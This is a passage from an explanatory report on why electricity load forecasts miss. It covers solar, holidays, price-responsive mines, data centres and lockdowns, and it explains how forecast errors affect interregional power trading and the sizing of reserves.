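Clouds raise the load that grid operators see by reducing the output of rooftop solar panels. Suppose customers use 20,000 MW at noon and their panels supply 3,000 MW, so the operator sees a load of 17,000 MW. If cloud cuts the panels' output by 40%, the operator sees 18,200 MW, even though customers are using the same amount of electricity. On a hot day, cloud also cools buildings and reduces the use of air conditioning, which lowers the load.

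A model trained on metered load learns the net effect of cloud on load during its training years. As customers add solar panels, that effect changes and the learned coefficient becomes outdated. PJM estimates the panels' output separately, but this depends on knowing how many there are and how much sun they will get.

Wildfire smoke can make estimates of rooftop solar output wrong. Grid Status (2025), a company that tracks grid data, reported that New York's forecast of rooftop output was more than 500 MW too high on Monday 4 August 2025 and 1,000 MW too low the next day. The second error was nearly 6% of the state's average load. Upstate zones swung widely, while the zones around New York City, with more than half the load, stayed closer to forecast. EPRI, the industry's research institute, notes in its *Load Forecasting Initiative* that smoke can affect grids hundreds of miles downwind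 by dimming the sun and changing the temperature.

Load forecasts are increasingly exposed to errors in predicted rooftop solar output. ERCOT's *2025 LTLF Report* (2025) puts the maximum output of rooftop panels in Texas at about 1,200 MW in 2025 and 6,000 MW in 2031. A 20% error in predicted output would therefore rise from 240 MW to 1,200 MW, which is close to ERCOT's average day-ahead load error in 2025.

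### Days with few precedents

A model estimates a holiday's effect on load by averaging past examples. Suppose the difference between Thanksgiving load and an ordinary Thursday's load varies by 2% of load from year to year. Three Thanksgivings would give the average difference to within about 1.2% (2% ÷ √3), while 150 ordinary Thursdays with the same variation would give their average load to within about 0.16%. More computing power doesn't reduce the holiday error, because the data contain too few Thanksgivings.

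Requiring past holidays to match the forecast day more closely leaves a model fewer examples to learn from. In *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load Using Rule-based Triple Seasonal Methods*, Arora and Taylor (2013) used nine years of British load data to test four rules for choosing which past holiday a model should copy. One rule required the same holiday on the same weekday. New Year's Day 2008 was a Tuesday, so the rule went back to 2002, when the economy and people's appliances were different. This rule generally did worst, possibly also because it treated all the days around Christmas as alike. The best rule for most methods required only that both holidays fall on a weekday or both on a weekend, with some extra conditions for Easter and the days around Christmas. It roughly halved holiday error compared with models that gave holidays no special treatment. Neural networks did worse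 than simpler methods given the same rules.

Special days made up about 5% of the data, or 18 days in the test year. If a forecast misses by 1.5% on ordinary days and 3% on those 18, the annual average rises only to about 1.57%, so a forecast can have a good annual average despite serious errors on holidays.

Some forecast errors on rare days recur consistently enough to correct. Grid Status found that in the nine years to 2024, PJM's load on Halloween evening, when children go door to door, was below almost all of PJM's forecasts. That record is enough to justify lowering the forecast for that evening.

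The first cold spell of a season is harder to forecast. PJM listed modelling load for the first cold event among its challenges in the cold wave of 12 to 16 December 2025, along with temperatures that fell lower than forecast. By the first cold spell, a model has had no new data on severe cold for nine or ten months, and customers may have installed electric heating since. EPRI proposes data augmentation, which adds artificial variations on the few extreme events in the record. This gives the model more training examples, but their accuracy depends on the assumptions used to create them.

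### Demand that follows business decisions

Homes and offices respond to weather in broadly similar ways, and their millions of small decisions average out. A cryptocurrency mine's load depends on a single decision by its owner, who shuts it down when electricity costs more than the computers earn. If the break-even price is $80 per MWh, the mine runs at full power at $75 and stops at $85. A small error in the expected price can therefore make the demand forecast wrong by the mine's whole load.

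The most evidence comes from Texas. Large customers there react to price, and they also try to avoid a transmission charge based on how much power they draw during the grid's peak in each month from June to September. Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes* explains that those who avoid the peaks shift the cost onto other customers. On 18 August 2025, load peaked at 83,878 MW. Woodfin and Collins (2025), in *Summer 2025 Operational and Market Review*, estimate that the peak would have been 88,530 MW if mines had not cut up to 3,151 MW and customers avoiding the charge another 1,501 MW. The cuts came to 5.5% of actual load, more than three times the operator's average day-ahead error. A forecast would have been far too high if it ignored these cuts, or far too low if it assumed them and the customers kept running.

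Forecasting these cuts means predicting when customers expect the peak, whether or not it comes then. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) describes the Texas operator's models, which it retrains daily to forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next seven days by the hour. To judge which days customers will treat as a possible peak, ERCOT combines this year's loads, the forecast for the coming week and last year's loads scaled up for growth, and picks the 11 highest days. If a coming day is among them, the model applies the pattern of cuts from past days when customers responded strongly.

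Outside those four months, mines cut mainly when supply is tight, often as the sun sets. One of ERCOT's models estimates the tightness as

margin = thermal capacity + solar + wind − plants out of service − load

and looks up how mines behaved at similar margins. This ties the load forecast to the wind forecast. If wind comes in 4,000 MW below forecast, the margin shrinks by 4,000 MW, prices rise and mines shut down, so load comes in below forecast too.

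Data-centre demand is steadier, which should make a typical hour easier to forecast. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) puts Dominion's data-centre load at about 5,000 MW, or 15 to 20% of its demand, with little response to temperature outside summer. But the level of that load is hard to forecast because it rises when an owner finishes a building or fills it with computers. In PJM's test, XGBoost did not improve on the production forecast in Dominion until the researchers corrected the resulting bias.

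Approved capacity is a poor guide to how much power large loads will use. ERCOT (2026) reported in its July overview that it had approved 9,456 MW of large loads to connect, but the sites' individual peaks that month added up to only 4,370 MW. A forecaster who assumed full use would have overestimated their demand by more than 5,000 MW.

Electricity demand from AI data centres can also change quickly. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center*, attribute the swings to bursts of user requests and interruptions in training runs. Their forecasting method learns from power readings from the data centre's processors, and system operators seldom have those readings. Motley (2026), in *Emerging Large Loads in CAISO*, says operators often treat large loads as ordinary demand that follows the area's usual pattern, and lack live measurements from them.

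No operator appears to have published how much these customers add to its day-ahead or hour-ahead error. *Data Center Accuracy Report* (Boyd, 2026) introduced PJM's new yearly check on data-centre forecasts in June, but that check covers the long-term forecast. The Texas cuts show how large the error could be, but not how large it usually is.

### When everyone changes at once

The lockdowns of spring 2020 are the best-documented case of distribution shift, a change that makes past data a poor guide. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) reports that California's day-ahead forecasts were on average 1.28% too high in April 2019 and 5.39% too high in April 2020. By then Californians had been at home for about a month, and forecasters had already adjusted their methods. The effect in Germany was less clear, because its forecasts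 went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, a smaller average bias in the opposite direction.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, measured how quickly a model can recover. They used observed temperatures throughout, so none of the error comes from weather forecasts.

| Method | Before lockdown, MAPE | First month, MAPE | Next seven weeks, MAPE |
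|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, unchanged | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Adaptive model, no special treatment of the lockdown | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Adaptive model with a break set at the lockdown | not applicable | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Blend of 12 models | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The adaptive models use a Kalman filter, which compares each forecast with the actual load and moves the model's coefficients part of the way towards the value that would have been right. The size of the step depends on how uncertain the filter's settings say the coefficients are. In the simplest case, with one coefficient and a lasting 10% error, the error left after *n* days is

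10% ÷ (1 + n × P)

where P is the uncertainty about the coefficient relative to the ordinary noise in load. After years of stable data P might be 0.05, and the forecast would still be off by 7.4% after a week, about three quarters of the original error. If the forecaster declares a break and resets P to 1, the error after a week is down to 1.25%. But a P that is always high would make the model chase noise in normal times, so somebody has to decide that a break has happened. Obst and colleagues set the date themselves, with the lockdown already on record.

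One blend of forecasts for French demand during lockdown included a crude model that treated every day as a Saturday. This model was poor alone, with an error of 6.09% in the first month, but adding it cut the blend's error from 3.01% to 2.54% because it forecast too low while the others forecast too high. Adjusting the French model by the change seen in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, cut the RMSE on the first two days from 3,005 to 1,984 MW. Italy then recovered faster than France, so the adjustment made the forecast worse, with an error of 6.09% in the later weeks.

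Forecast errors also arise when demand recovers from a drop. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a model that learned the low demand of spring 2020 and projected it forward, so its forecasts stayed too low for much of the following year.

Data on people's movements can show a shift while it is happening. Chen and colleagues added phone-based measures of driving and public transport use, and pooled several regions because each had only a few months of data. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that such data cut the error during lockdowns by about 25 to 40%, or 2 to 4 percentage points. In both studies, the researchers knew in hindsight which data would matter. The next shift may have a different cause, such as a new data centre, which movement data would not capture.

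### Causes and remedies

| Cause | Measured size | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast error | PJM's explanation for all eight peak misses over 3% in June 2026; perhaps 17 to 31% of squared error on average | Better inputs: averaging three weather forecasts cut French error by 4.3% in 2024 |
| Rooftop solar | New York's rooftop forecast was over 500 MW too high one day and 1,000 MW too low the next, in smoke | New data on panels and their output; better cloud and smoke forecasts |
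| Holidays | Simple rules roughly halved the error on Britain's special days | A better model, with rules that people write |
| First cold spell | PJM names it as a cause but gives no separate figure | More examples, possibly artificial ones; better temperature forecasts |
| Customers who respond to price or peak charges | Cuts of about 4,650 MW at the Texas peak of 18 August 2025; effect on forecast error unpublished | New data: live readings from large sites, and better price forecasts |
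| Data centres | Load in Dominion grew by 500 MW in 2023, more than the typical forecast error there; effect on current error unpublished | New data on when sites will expand; a model that corrects recent bias |
| Sudden change in behaviour | French error rose from 1.39% to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, or 2.73% with an adaptive model | A better model, plus a person or a new data source to signal the break |

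## How do forecasts shape the daily and hourly trade of power between regions?

When demand exceeds the forecast, a grid operator can run more of its own plants or import more power from its neighbours. By then, though, traders and operators have already arranged most of the day's imports, partly on the basis of the same forecast. New England relies on imports most when power is expensive. Its net imports (imports minus exports) averaged about 930 MW in 2025, but more than 2,700 MW in hours when the day-ahead price reached $100 per MWh, according to the *2025 Annual Markets Report* (2026) by ISO New England's internal market monitor.

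### From a trader's offer to a physical flow

An interchange schedule is the agreed flow of power between two regions for a given hour or quarter-hour. Most schedules start with a trader. For example, a trader who expects power at 18:00 on Wednesday to be cheaper in New York than in New England might bid on Tuesday to buy 100 MW in New York's day-ahead market and offer to sell 100 MW in New England's. The two markets clear separately, so the trade goes ahead only if both accept it. The agreement between New York's grid operator, NYISO, and New England's requires their staff to compare lists, checking each transaction and the net total the day before, shortly before the power flows, and on the next business day.

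On Wednesday the trader can still change the bid until 75 minutes before the hour. Software then sets the flow for each quarter-hour. Plants in New York raise their output, and plants in New England cut theirs, over ten minutes centred on the start of the quarter-hour.

The power sold in a trade does not flow along one particular line, so each operator's control system adds up the flows on all the lines that cross its boundary, compares the total with the schedule, and adjusts the output of its own plants to close the gap. If New England has scheduled 1,000 MW of imports and its load comes in 300 MW above forecast, most of the missing power at first comes from plants elsewhere in the eastern interconnection, and imports rise towards 1,300 MW. Over the next few minutes, New England's controls raise the output of its own plants until imports fall back to 1,000 MW.

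Load forecasts affect this trade on both days. On Tuesday, buyers' estimates of what their customers will use raise or lower the two regions' prices, and the gap between the prices attracts the trader. Since March 2025 the New England operator's own load forecast has also mattered, because the day-ahead market must now schedule enough physical supply to meet it. Imports count towards that supply and earn an extra payment for it.

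The ISO-NE External Market Monitor found a participant collecting this payment for imports that usually did not arrive. Suppose the day-ahead price is $60 per MWh, the extra payment is $5 and the real-time price is $90. The participant sells 100 MW of imports day-ahead and buys 100 MW at the same location as a purely financial bet. If the imports never flow, the participant loses $25 per MWh on the sale, because it collects $65 and buys the power back at $90. It gains $30 on the bet, because it bought at $60 and sold at $90. It therefore makes $5 per MWh without delivering any power. The operator has counted those 100 MW towards meeting its load forecast, so it may buy too little backup from plants that could have run.

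The grid operators in New York and New England each use their forecast of load over the next few hours to forecast prices, and those forecast prices determine which trades between the two regions go ahead.

### Who pays when load departs from the forecast

Companies that buy power for their customers pay for most of the difference between forecast and actual demand. Suppose a company bought 1,000 MW for one hour at a day-ahead price of $60 per MWh, and its customers use 1,030 MW. It buys the other 30 MW at the real-time price. At $90 per MWh, that costs $2,700, or $900 more than it would have cost the day before. If its customers use only 970 MW, it sells 30 MW back at the real-time price, which is likely to be low if other buyers also overestimated demand.

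Traders whose imports or exports flow as scheduled in the day-ahead market are largely protected from the real-time price, but those who enter the market on the day depend on the operators' price forecasts. At most of New England's borders, the operator makes up a trader's loss if it scheduled the trade on a forecast price that turned out to be wrong. These payments, a form of uplift, came to only about $0.9 million in 2025. Traders at the main border with New York get no such payment, so they bear the cost of the operators' forecast errors themselves.

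### Trading on forecast prices

That border uses coordinated transaction scheduling, under which two operators share their price forecasts and clear trades every 15 minutes. A trader submits one bid, which is the smallest price difference that would make the trade worthwhile. The software accepts it if

forecast price in the destination − forecast price in the origin ≥ bid

A trader who bids $5 to send power from New York to New England gets a schedule whenever New England's forecast price is at least $5 higher.

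Every quarter-hour, New England's software forecasts the region's price at the border for each of the next ten quarter-hours. It does this for seven possible levels of flow, though the agreement allows up to 11. Its inputs include the load forecast, the wind forecast, transmission limits, plant owners' offers and the operators' own changes. New York's software combines the forecast prices with traders' bids and chooses the flow while scheduling New York's own plants and its other borders. It sends the planned flows back to New England, which uses them in its next round of forecasts. By the time the power flows, the price forecast is about 40 minutes old.

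The number of flow levels matters because trade changes prices. In this invented example, power flows from New York to New England over a line that can carry 800 MW.

| Flow to New England (MW) | Forecast price in New England ($/MWh) | Forecast price in New York ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 48 |
| 200 | 62 | 50 |
| 400 | 58 | 52 |
| 600 | 54 | 54 |
| 800 | 50 | 56 |

If enough traders bid close to zero, the software schedules 600 MW, where the two prices meet. If every trader wants at least $6, it stops at 400 MW. If New England sent only the $66 price it expects with no trade, the software would treat that as the price at every level of flow and fill the line. The last 200 MW would come from New York plants that cost more to run than the New England plants they displaced. PJM also sends New York a single price, for one fixed level of flow.

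### How a 100 MW miss reverses a trade

In the example that New England's external monitor used, the load forecast is 100 MW too low and the price is $70 instead of $50. Suppose that New York's price is $60, as forecast.

| | Forecast 40 minutes ahead | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New England load (MW) | 15,000 | 15,100 |
| New England price ($/MWh) | 50 | 70 |
| New York price ($/MWh) | 60 | 60 |
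| Direction that saves money | to New York | to New England |

A trader who bid $5 per MWh gets a schedule to send 200 MW to New York for a quarter-hour, which is 50 MWh. The trader expected to make $500 but loses $500, paying $70 per MWh in New England and receiving $60 in New York. The two regions also spend about $500 more on generation than they would have without the trade, because a plant that costs $70 per MWh runs in New England while one that costs $60 stands idle in New York. New England's operator, already 100 MW short, has to find another 200 MW for the export.

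An extra 100 MW raises the price by $20 only when the supply curve is steep, such as during an evening peak when the next available plant is expensive. On an ordinary afternoon the effect is much smaller. The external monitor's 2024 market review for NYISO found that, from about 10:00 to 18:00, New York's scheduling software used a load figure averaging about 95 MW above the load in dispatch. This contributed to an average price gap of only $1.40 per MWh. An error of 100 MW therefore reverses a trade mainly when the two regions' prices are already close or when supply is tight.

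On 24 June 2025, New England ran short of reserves for three hours. The scheduling software forecast that New England's price would be $615 higher than New York's, so it scheduled an average of 540 MW of imports from New York. But New York was short as well, and its price turned out to be $200 higher than New England's, so judged by price, the power flowed the wrong way for the whole event.

New England, however, charges for shortages mostly through a penalty scheme separate from the energy price, and net importers earned an extra $9,337 per MWh under it that day. New York's energy price was $200 higher, but that does not show that New York needed the power more. The price forecast was still off by more than $800 when the operators most needed it.

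### How often the power flows the wrong way

In 2025, power on the main border between New York and New England flowed towards the more expensive region in 55% of quarter-hours, little better than chance. ISO New England reports similar figures for each of the previous four years. The two prices differed by $18.16 per MWh on average, whichever was higher, and the forecast of the difference was off by an average of $14.77. A trader who relied on that forecast would often have been wrong about which region would be more expensive.

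Forecast error only partly explains why power sometimes flowed in the wrong direction. Power flowed into New England 83% of the time, partly because buyers there pay more for certificates showing that power came from renewable sources. If the price difference includes the certificates' value, power flowed in the right direction in 77% of quarter-hours. This explains the traders' behavior, but the certificates do not reduce the fuel that the two regions burn.

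Much of the flow was also settled the day before. More than half of the trades that cleared on this border in real time carried bids below −$50, so the traders would send power even to a region where it was expected to be worth $50 less. About 83% of these trades matched a position in the day-ahead market. A trader who sells imports a day ahead and fails to deliver has to buy the power back at an unknown price, and an extreme bid makes sure it flows. The software can't reverse such a trade when the forecast changes, so much of the flow still depends on the previous day's expectations of load and price, however good the later forecast is. As a result, an average of 232 MW of flow that could have brought the two prices closer together went unused.

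Prices also change too quickly for a 40-minute-old forecast. Pfeifenberger (2026), in *RTO Market Seams*, a presentation from the consultancy Brattle, reports that in 2023 the real-time price difference between PJM and New York changed sign 49 times a day, or about every 29 minutes. In the day-ahead market it changed sign about three times a day. Across that border, prices differed by more than $5 per MWh in 4,218 hours of the year, and power flowed the wrong way in 1,641 of them, or 39%. The figures for PJM and MISO were 1,519 of 3,331 hours, or 46%. (The percentages printed in the presentation, 50% and 43%, don't match its own counts of hours.)

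A better load forecast would close only part of the gap between scheduling prices and dispatch prices. New York's market monitor attributed 15% of the 2024 gap to load forecast errors and another 9 to 10% to wind and solar forecasts. Transmission accounted for 36%, because outages and unplanned flows from neighbouring grids changed how much power New York's lines could carry. About 20% came from timing. For example, the scheduling software assumes that a trade reaches its full level exactly on the quarter-hour, while the dispatch software assumes it does so five minutes later. When demand climbs steeply in the evening, that mismatch is enough to create a price gap even if both programs have a perfect load forecast.

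Manual changes to the load figure are part of the 15%. In New England, too, the price forecasts sent to New York use much the same inputs as the later look-ahead periods of the commitment tool, whose evening prices were too high on average. If these forecasts have the same bias, they would attract too many imports into New England at the evening peak.

### What the trading saves, and what fees cost

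In June 2026 the ISO-NE External Market Monitor estimated that coordinated scheduling saved more than $52 million in production costs between New York and New England from 2021 through 2025, and $5 million between PJM and New York. For comparison, the monitor estimated flows under the previous system of hourly schedules from those that New York's software planned 30 minutes before each hour. Those plans already included some benefit from coordinated scheduling, so the savings estimate is probably too low.

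Trade can save $52 million even if the flow is right only 55% of the time. The percentage counts every quarter-hour equally, whether the price gap is 10 cents or $500, while the savings depend on the size of the gap and the amount of power moved.

The monitor attributes the difference between the borders partly to fees. New York charges exporters to PJM $5 to $8 per MWh, and PJM adds smaller charges, while New York and New England charge each other's traders nothing. If power is $6 cheaper in New York and the fee is $7, nobody will trade, although each MWh moved would save $6. From 2020 to 2024, traders on the New England border submitted an average of about 1,215 MW of bids between −$10 and +$10, the kind that respond to small price differences, compared with 180 MW on the PJM border. Real-time trades on the New England border earned a gross profit of only about $0.25 per MWh, which suggests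 that competition had removed most of the predictable price gap. On the PJM border, profits per MWh were much higher and volumes much lower.

The export fees raise little money. In 2024, New York collected about $1.1 million from real-time exports to PJM, and PJM collected about $3.5 million from real-time exports to New York. New York's market monitor argues that price-sensitive exporters add nothing to the cost of the grid, because planners size it for its own customers. The monitor also argues that lower fees might bring in more revenue by encouraging trade, which is plausible but untested.

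The other reason is the quality of the price forecasts. New England sends seven prices for each quarter-hour, while PJM sends one. It is hard to say whether fees or forecasts matter more, because the two borders differ in both. Improving PJM's forecast but keeping the fees would probably change little, since a trader facing a $7 fee has little use for a better forecast.

The monitor doubts that better forecasting can help much more while forecasts must be made 40 minutes ahead. It recommends that PJM and MISO adjust the flow between them every five minutes, using the latest real-time prices in each region. It estimated that this would save far more than their current process. It also suggests considering the same change for New York and New England, but has not published an estimate for that border. A five-minute process would remove load forecast error from most of the decision, because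 the dispatch price already reflects actual load.

### Should the operators set the flow themselves?

Brattle's *Intertie Optimization FAQs and Implementation Principles* describes a more ambitious proposal, in which grid operators, not traders, would make the final adjustments to flows between regions. Traders would arrange their deals as they do now until about 20 minutes before delivery. The operators would then use whatever capacity remained on the lines between their regions, adjusting the flow every five minutes as part of dispatch, much as they already do on lines within each region.

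In the simplest version, each operator gives the other a short supply curve showing the cost of sending slightly more or less power. The receiving operator's dispatch software treats the neighbour as another power plant at the end of a line. If power costs $30 per MWh in the exporting region and $50 in the importing one, each MWh moved yields a gain of $20, which the two regions would share, perhaps equally, and credit to the transmission owners. In a more detailed version, the operators would also tell each other which lines are close to their limits. In simulations by New England's staff, that version achieved 99% of the savings of a single dispatch for both regions, according to Pfeifenberger.

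The operators of New York and New England proposed joint optimisation in 2011 and estimated that it would have cut production costs by $77 million between 2006 and 2010, but they adopted coordinated scheduling instead. FERC's 2012 order left open the possibility of replacing that system with one that would save more. PJM's market monitor has recommended joint optimisation every year since 2014.

Estimates of the gain vary widely. Pfeifenberger puts it at $50 to $60 million a year for every 1,000 MW of capacity between SPP, MISO and PJM, and calls the underlying analysis a high "book-end" estimate. The 2011 study's figures come to about $15 million a year for the whole New York–New England border. Pfeifenberger cites a finding by NREL, a US national laboratory, of up to $3 billion a year in unused value on 32 connections between US markets. That total assumes price gaps stay the same as more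 power flows, but trade would narrow them in practice. Brattle wrote its original proposal for clean-energy groups and companies that build transmission lines, which would benefit from higher-value connections.

Brattle has answered most of the critics' objections. One objection is that transmission owners would lose the fees that traders pay. Brattle replies that no fees would be lost, because the operators would use only capacity that would otherwise stand idle. But some fees could be lost, because some traders who now pay them might stop trading and leave the operators to move the power. The fees on New York's border with PJM came to less than $5 million in 2024, so the loss would be small if the savings were anywhere near the estimates.

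Another objection is that an independent operator would be taking positions in its own market. Brattle replies that the operator would not own any power and would settle payments at market prices, as it already does between plants and buyers within its region. Neighbouring operators would not have to merge their dispatch software, although a shared program can also work, as it does in each of the two real-time imbalance markets in the western US.

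Reliability raises harder questions, because if PJM can change its exports to MISO every five minutes, MISO's dispatchers have to plan for imports that may disappear. The software could limit how fast the flow changes, but a strict limit would also reduce the savings. In some of PJM's reserve shortages in April and June 2026, trade with its neighbours was changing while load or generation also shifted unfavourably. An operator would still have to forecast net load, and now its neighbour's too, to decide which slow-starting plants to start, because five-minute dispatch cannot call on them.

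### Europe sets prices and flows together

European operators have used a form of joint optimisation in the day-ahead market since 2006, when Belgium, France and the Netherlands linked their markets. Buyers and sellers now submit bids for each price zone (often a whole country) by noon the day before. One program then chooses the cheapest bids across the whole area together with the flows between zones. If power costs €40 per MWh in one zone and €60 in the next, the program sends more across until the prices meet or the line is full. When a 1,000 MW line fills with prices at €45 and €55, the operators collect the €10 difference on each megawatt-hour, or €10,000 an hour. Traders do not have to predict which zone will have the higher price or reserve space on the line.

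Load forecasts still matter because the program that matches bids can work only with the bids it receives. Suppliers base their bids on their own forecasts of their customers' demand, and transmission operators use forecasts of load and generation to decide, about two days ahead, how much capacity to offer. Since June 2022, the program has also accounted for how each trade would load individual lines in much of western and central Europe, and the Nordic countries have since adopted the same method.

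For delivery from 1 October 2025, the coupled market moved from hourly to 15-minute prices in most of Europe. A supplier whose customers use 900 MW at 18:00 and 1,100 MW by 19:00 can now buy a different amount for each quarter-hour. Under hourly products it would have bought 1,000 MW for the whole hour, leaving it with about 75 MW too much in the first quarter-hour and 75 MW too little in the last. To reduce these errors, the supplier needs a forecast with 15-minute steps, because copying an hourly average into all four quarters would leave them unchanged.

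After the auction, suppliers can correct their positions by trading within the day, until an hour or less before delivery. Any supplier still out of balance pays the transmission operator's imbalance price for that quarter-hour. This arrangement avoids the wrong-way flows that come from separate day-ahead markets, but until someone trades again, errors in the forecasts behind the bids still affect the flow between regions.

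### India's states pay for deviations

Each Indian state has an interchange schedule, which sets how much power it will draw from the national grid in each of the day's 96 blocks of 15 minutes. The state's distribution companies and control centre forecast demand for every block, subtract what the state's own plants will produce, and request the remainder from plants in which the state has a share or from the power exchanges. A regional control centre combines these requests into the schedule. The state can revise its requests during the day, but a revision takes about an hour and a half to take effect.

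A state pays directly when its demand departs from the forecast. For example, if it is scheduled to draw 5,000 MW but draws 5,200 MW for one 15-minute block, it uses an extra 50 MWh, or 50,000 kWh. At ₹5 per kWh, it owes ₹250,000 for that block. The rate depends on the size of the deviation and on the grid's frequency, so drawing too much costs more when the grid is short of power. The national regulator's revised rules for these charges took effect in September 2024.

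India's system gives each state a clear reason to forecast well, because the state pays for its own error in each time block. But the charge alone does not move power to where it is most valuable. A state that expects to be short has to find a seller, and may switch off some customers to avoid overdrawing from the grid. Forecast quality therefore affects customers more directly in India than in New England, where the operator can usually call on reserves first.

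### The western United States builds two markets

In the western United States, dozens of separate operators used to trade mainly through contracts agreed in advance. Since 2014, a growing number have joined CAISO's real-time market, whose software schedules transfers between them every 15 minutes and every five minutes, using transmission capacity that would otherwise go unused. The market charges no fee on these transfers. By 2025, its 22 areas had saved $8 billion, according to Pfeifenberger. That figure is CAISO's own count and includes savings from sharing a dispatch, which many of these areas had never done before, so it is a poor guide to what PJM and MISO could gain.

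The market extended to day-ahead trading in May 2026, when PacifiCorp became the first area outside California to take part. Before it can trade, each area must show that it has offered enough supply to cover its own forecast load plus a margin for uncertainty. Without that test, an area could forecast too little load, schedule too few plants, and rely on its neighbours to fill the gap.

SPP, the operator for the central plains, is preparing a rival day-ahead market called Markets+, which it planned to open in 2027. The West will then have two large markets with a new boundary between them. SPP's plan for 2026 was to design a way to optimise flows with any neighbouring market, starting with its own western markets and then discussing it with MISO. If that works, it would be the first test of the idea between large US markets. Otherwise, the western boundary could develop the same problems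 as the one between PJM and MISO.

### When neighbours are wrong together

Trade helps a region whose forecast was too low only if its neighbour has power to spare. That depends on whether their forecasts tend to err in the same direction.

Suppose two regions each have a forecast error with a spread (standard deviation) of 2,000 MW. The spread of their combined error is

√(2,000² + 2,000² + 2 × ρ × 2,000 × 2,000)

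where ρ is the correlation between the two errors.

| Correlation (ρ) | Spread of combined error (MW) | Spread of the difference between the errors (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,830 | about 2,830 |
| 0.8 | about 3,790 | about 1,260 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0 |

If the two regions' forecast errors are independent, about 29% of the total error cancels, and each region can often use the other's surplus. At a correlation of 0.8, only 5% cancels and shortages coincide more often. If the errors are normally distributed, both regions' loads will exceed their forecasts by more than 2,000 MW in about 2.5% of hours when the errors are independent, and in nearly 10% at a correlation of 0.8.

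The last column of the table shows that the difference between two regions is easier to predict when their forecast errors move together. The best direction for trade depends mostly on that difference. A heat wave that raises load in both places may leave the price gap almost unchanged, so the scheduled flow may still be right. Correlated errors do little harm to everyday trade, but they take away the help that each region was counting on in an emergency.

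Forecast errors in neighbouring regions move together mainly because of weather. A front that arrives half a day early cools both Ohio and Pennsylvania. Operators also buy forecasts from a small group of companies, many of which use the same few weather models, so two operators can make the same mistake about the same front. The correlation is likely to be highest in the widespread heat or cold that brings the highest loads, as on 24 June 2025, when New York and New England were short at the same time. During the cold of December 2022, neighbours cut exports to several regions.

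Lines between regions are worth most in those conditions. Research that Pfeifenberger cites from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that about half of their value comes from 5% of hours, mostly because of real-time conditions that nobody could have foreseen a day ahead. An operator would therefore learn little about how much help to expect from a correlation averaged over the year. The operator would need to measure the correlation on days when its own forecast was far too low, and few operators have enough such days on record to do this well.

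## How do operators insure against forecast error, and what does it cost?

An operator that can't count on its neighbours has to hold its own spare capacity. MISO, the operator for the central states, buys that capacity in layers, according to its *Load Forecast Uncertainty* (2026). Regulation reserve corrects imbalances over seconds to five minutes, ramp capability covers the next 10 to 30 minutes, and short-term reserve covers 30 minutes to three hours. MISO also keeps a margin of extra plants for the next day. Forecast error affects how much it needs of each of these four layers. A fifth layer, contingency reserve, covers the sudden loss of the largest plant.

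### Sizing reserves from past errors

The simplest way to size reserves uses the standard deviation of past forecast errors. If errors are normally distributed, load exceeds an unbiased forecast by more than 1.96 standard deviations in 2.5% of hours. In PJM's model test, the production forecast, probably made at 10:00, had a typical error of 1,909 MW, and XGBoost's was 1,523 MW. If these errors are taken as standard deviations, covering 97.5% of hours would take 1.96 × 1,909 = 3,742 MW of reserve with the production forecast and 1.96 × 1,523 = 2,985 MW with XGBoost. The better forecast would free about 760 MW, the output of a large gas plant.

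Forecast errors include more very large misses than a normal distribution would produce. PJM's error at the daily peak averaged about 1.7% over February, April, June and July 2026. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 2.2%, and a miss as large as the 7.47% one on 18 June would happen about once in four or five years. Misses of 6% or more would happen about twice a year, but PJM had two within nine days.

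This happens mostly because forecast errors vary more on stormy days than on settled ones. Suppose their standard deviation is 1,000 MW on nine days in ten and 3,000 MW on the tenth. The standard deviation over all days is about 1,340 MW, so an operator that assumes a single bell curve would hold 2,630 MW of reserve to cover 97.5% of hours.

| Reserve held | Coverage the bell curve promises | Hours not covered, settled days | Hours not covered, stormy days | Hours not covered, all days |
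|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,630 MW | 97.5% | 0.4% | 19% | 2.3% |
| 3,460 MW | 99.5% | under 0.1% | 12% | 1.3% |
| 4,150 MW | 99.9% | almost none | 8% | 0.8% |

In the first row, reserves look adequate on average but fall short in about one stormy hour in five. In the last row, shortfalls are eight times as common as the operator intended.

If an operator could tell settled days from stormy ones, it could hold 1,960 MW of reserve on settled days and 5,880 MW on stormy ones. This would cover 97.5% of hours on both kinds of day with an average of 2,350 MW, about 11% less than the fixed requirement.

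Instead of assuming a bell curve, operators can sort past errors and read off the percentile they want, but this relies on only a few bad days. Two years of data for one season cover about 180 days, so the 97th percentile for a given hour of the day depends on the five or six worst errors.

### A missing megawatt costs more than a spare one

The operator also has to decide which percentile to cover, and that depends on what each kind of miss costs.

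Suppose a missing megawatt costs $900 for an hour and a spare one costs $100. Let *p* be the probability that load stays below the scheduled level. Scheduling one more megawatt saves $900 if load turns out higher, which has probability 1 − *p*, and wastes $100 if it doesn't. It is worth adding capacity until the two balance:

900 × (1 − p) = 100 × p

This gives *p* = 0.9, so the operator should schedule to the 90th percentile of load. In general,

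best percentile = cost of a missing MW ÷ (cost of a missing MW + cost of a spare MW)

With normal errors and a spread of 1,909 MW, the 90th percentile is 1.28 × 1,909, or about 2,450 MW above the central forecast.

The best margin depends heavily on the cost of a missing megawatt, which nobody knows well. At New England's shortage penalty of $9,337 per MWh, the best percentile would be 98.9 and the margin would be about 80% larger. But the ISO-NE External Market Monitor considers that rate too high for modest shortages, which generally pose little threat to reliability, and recommends a penalty that varies with the size of the shortage.

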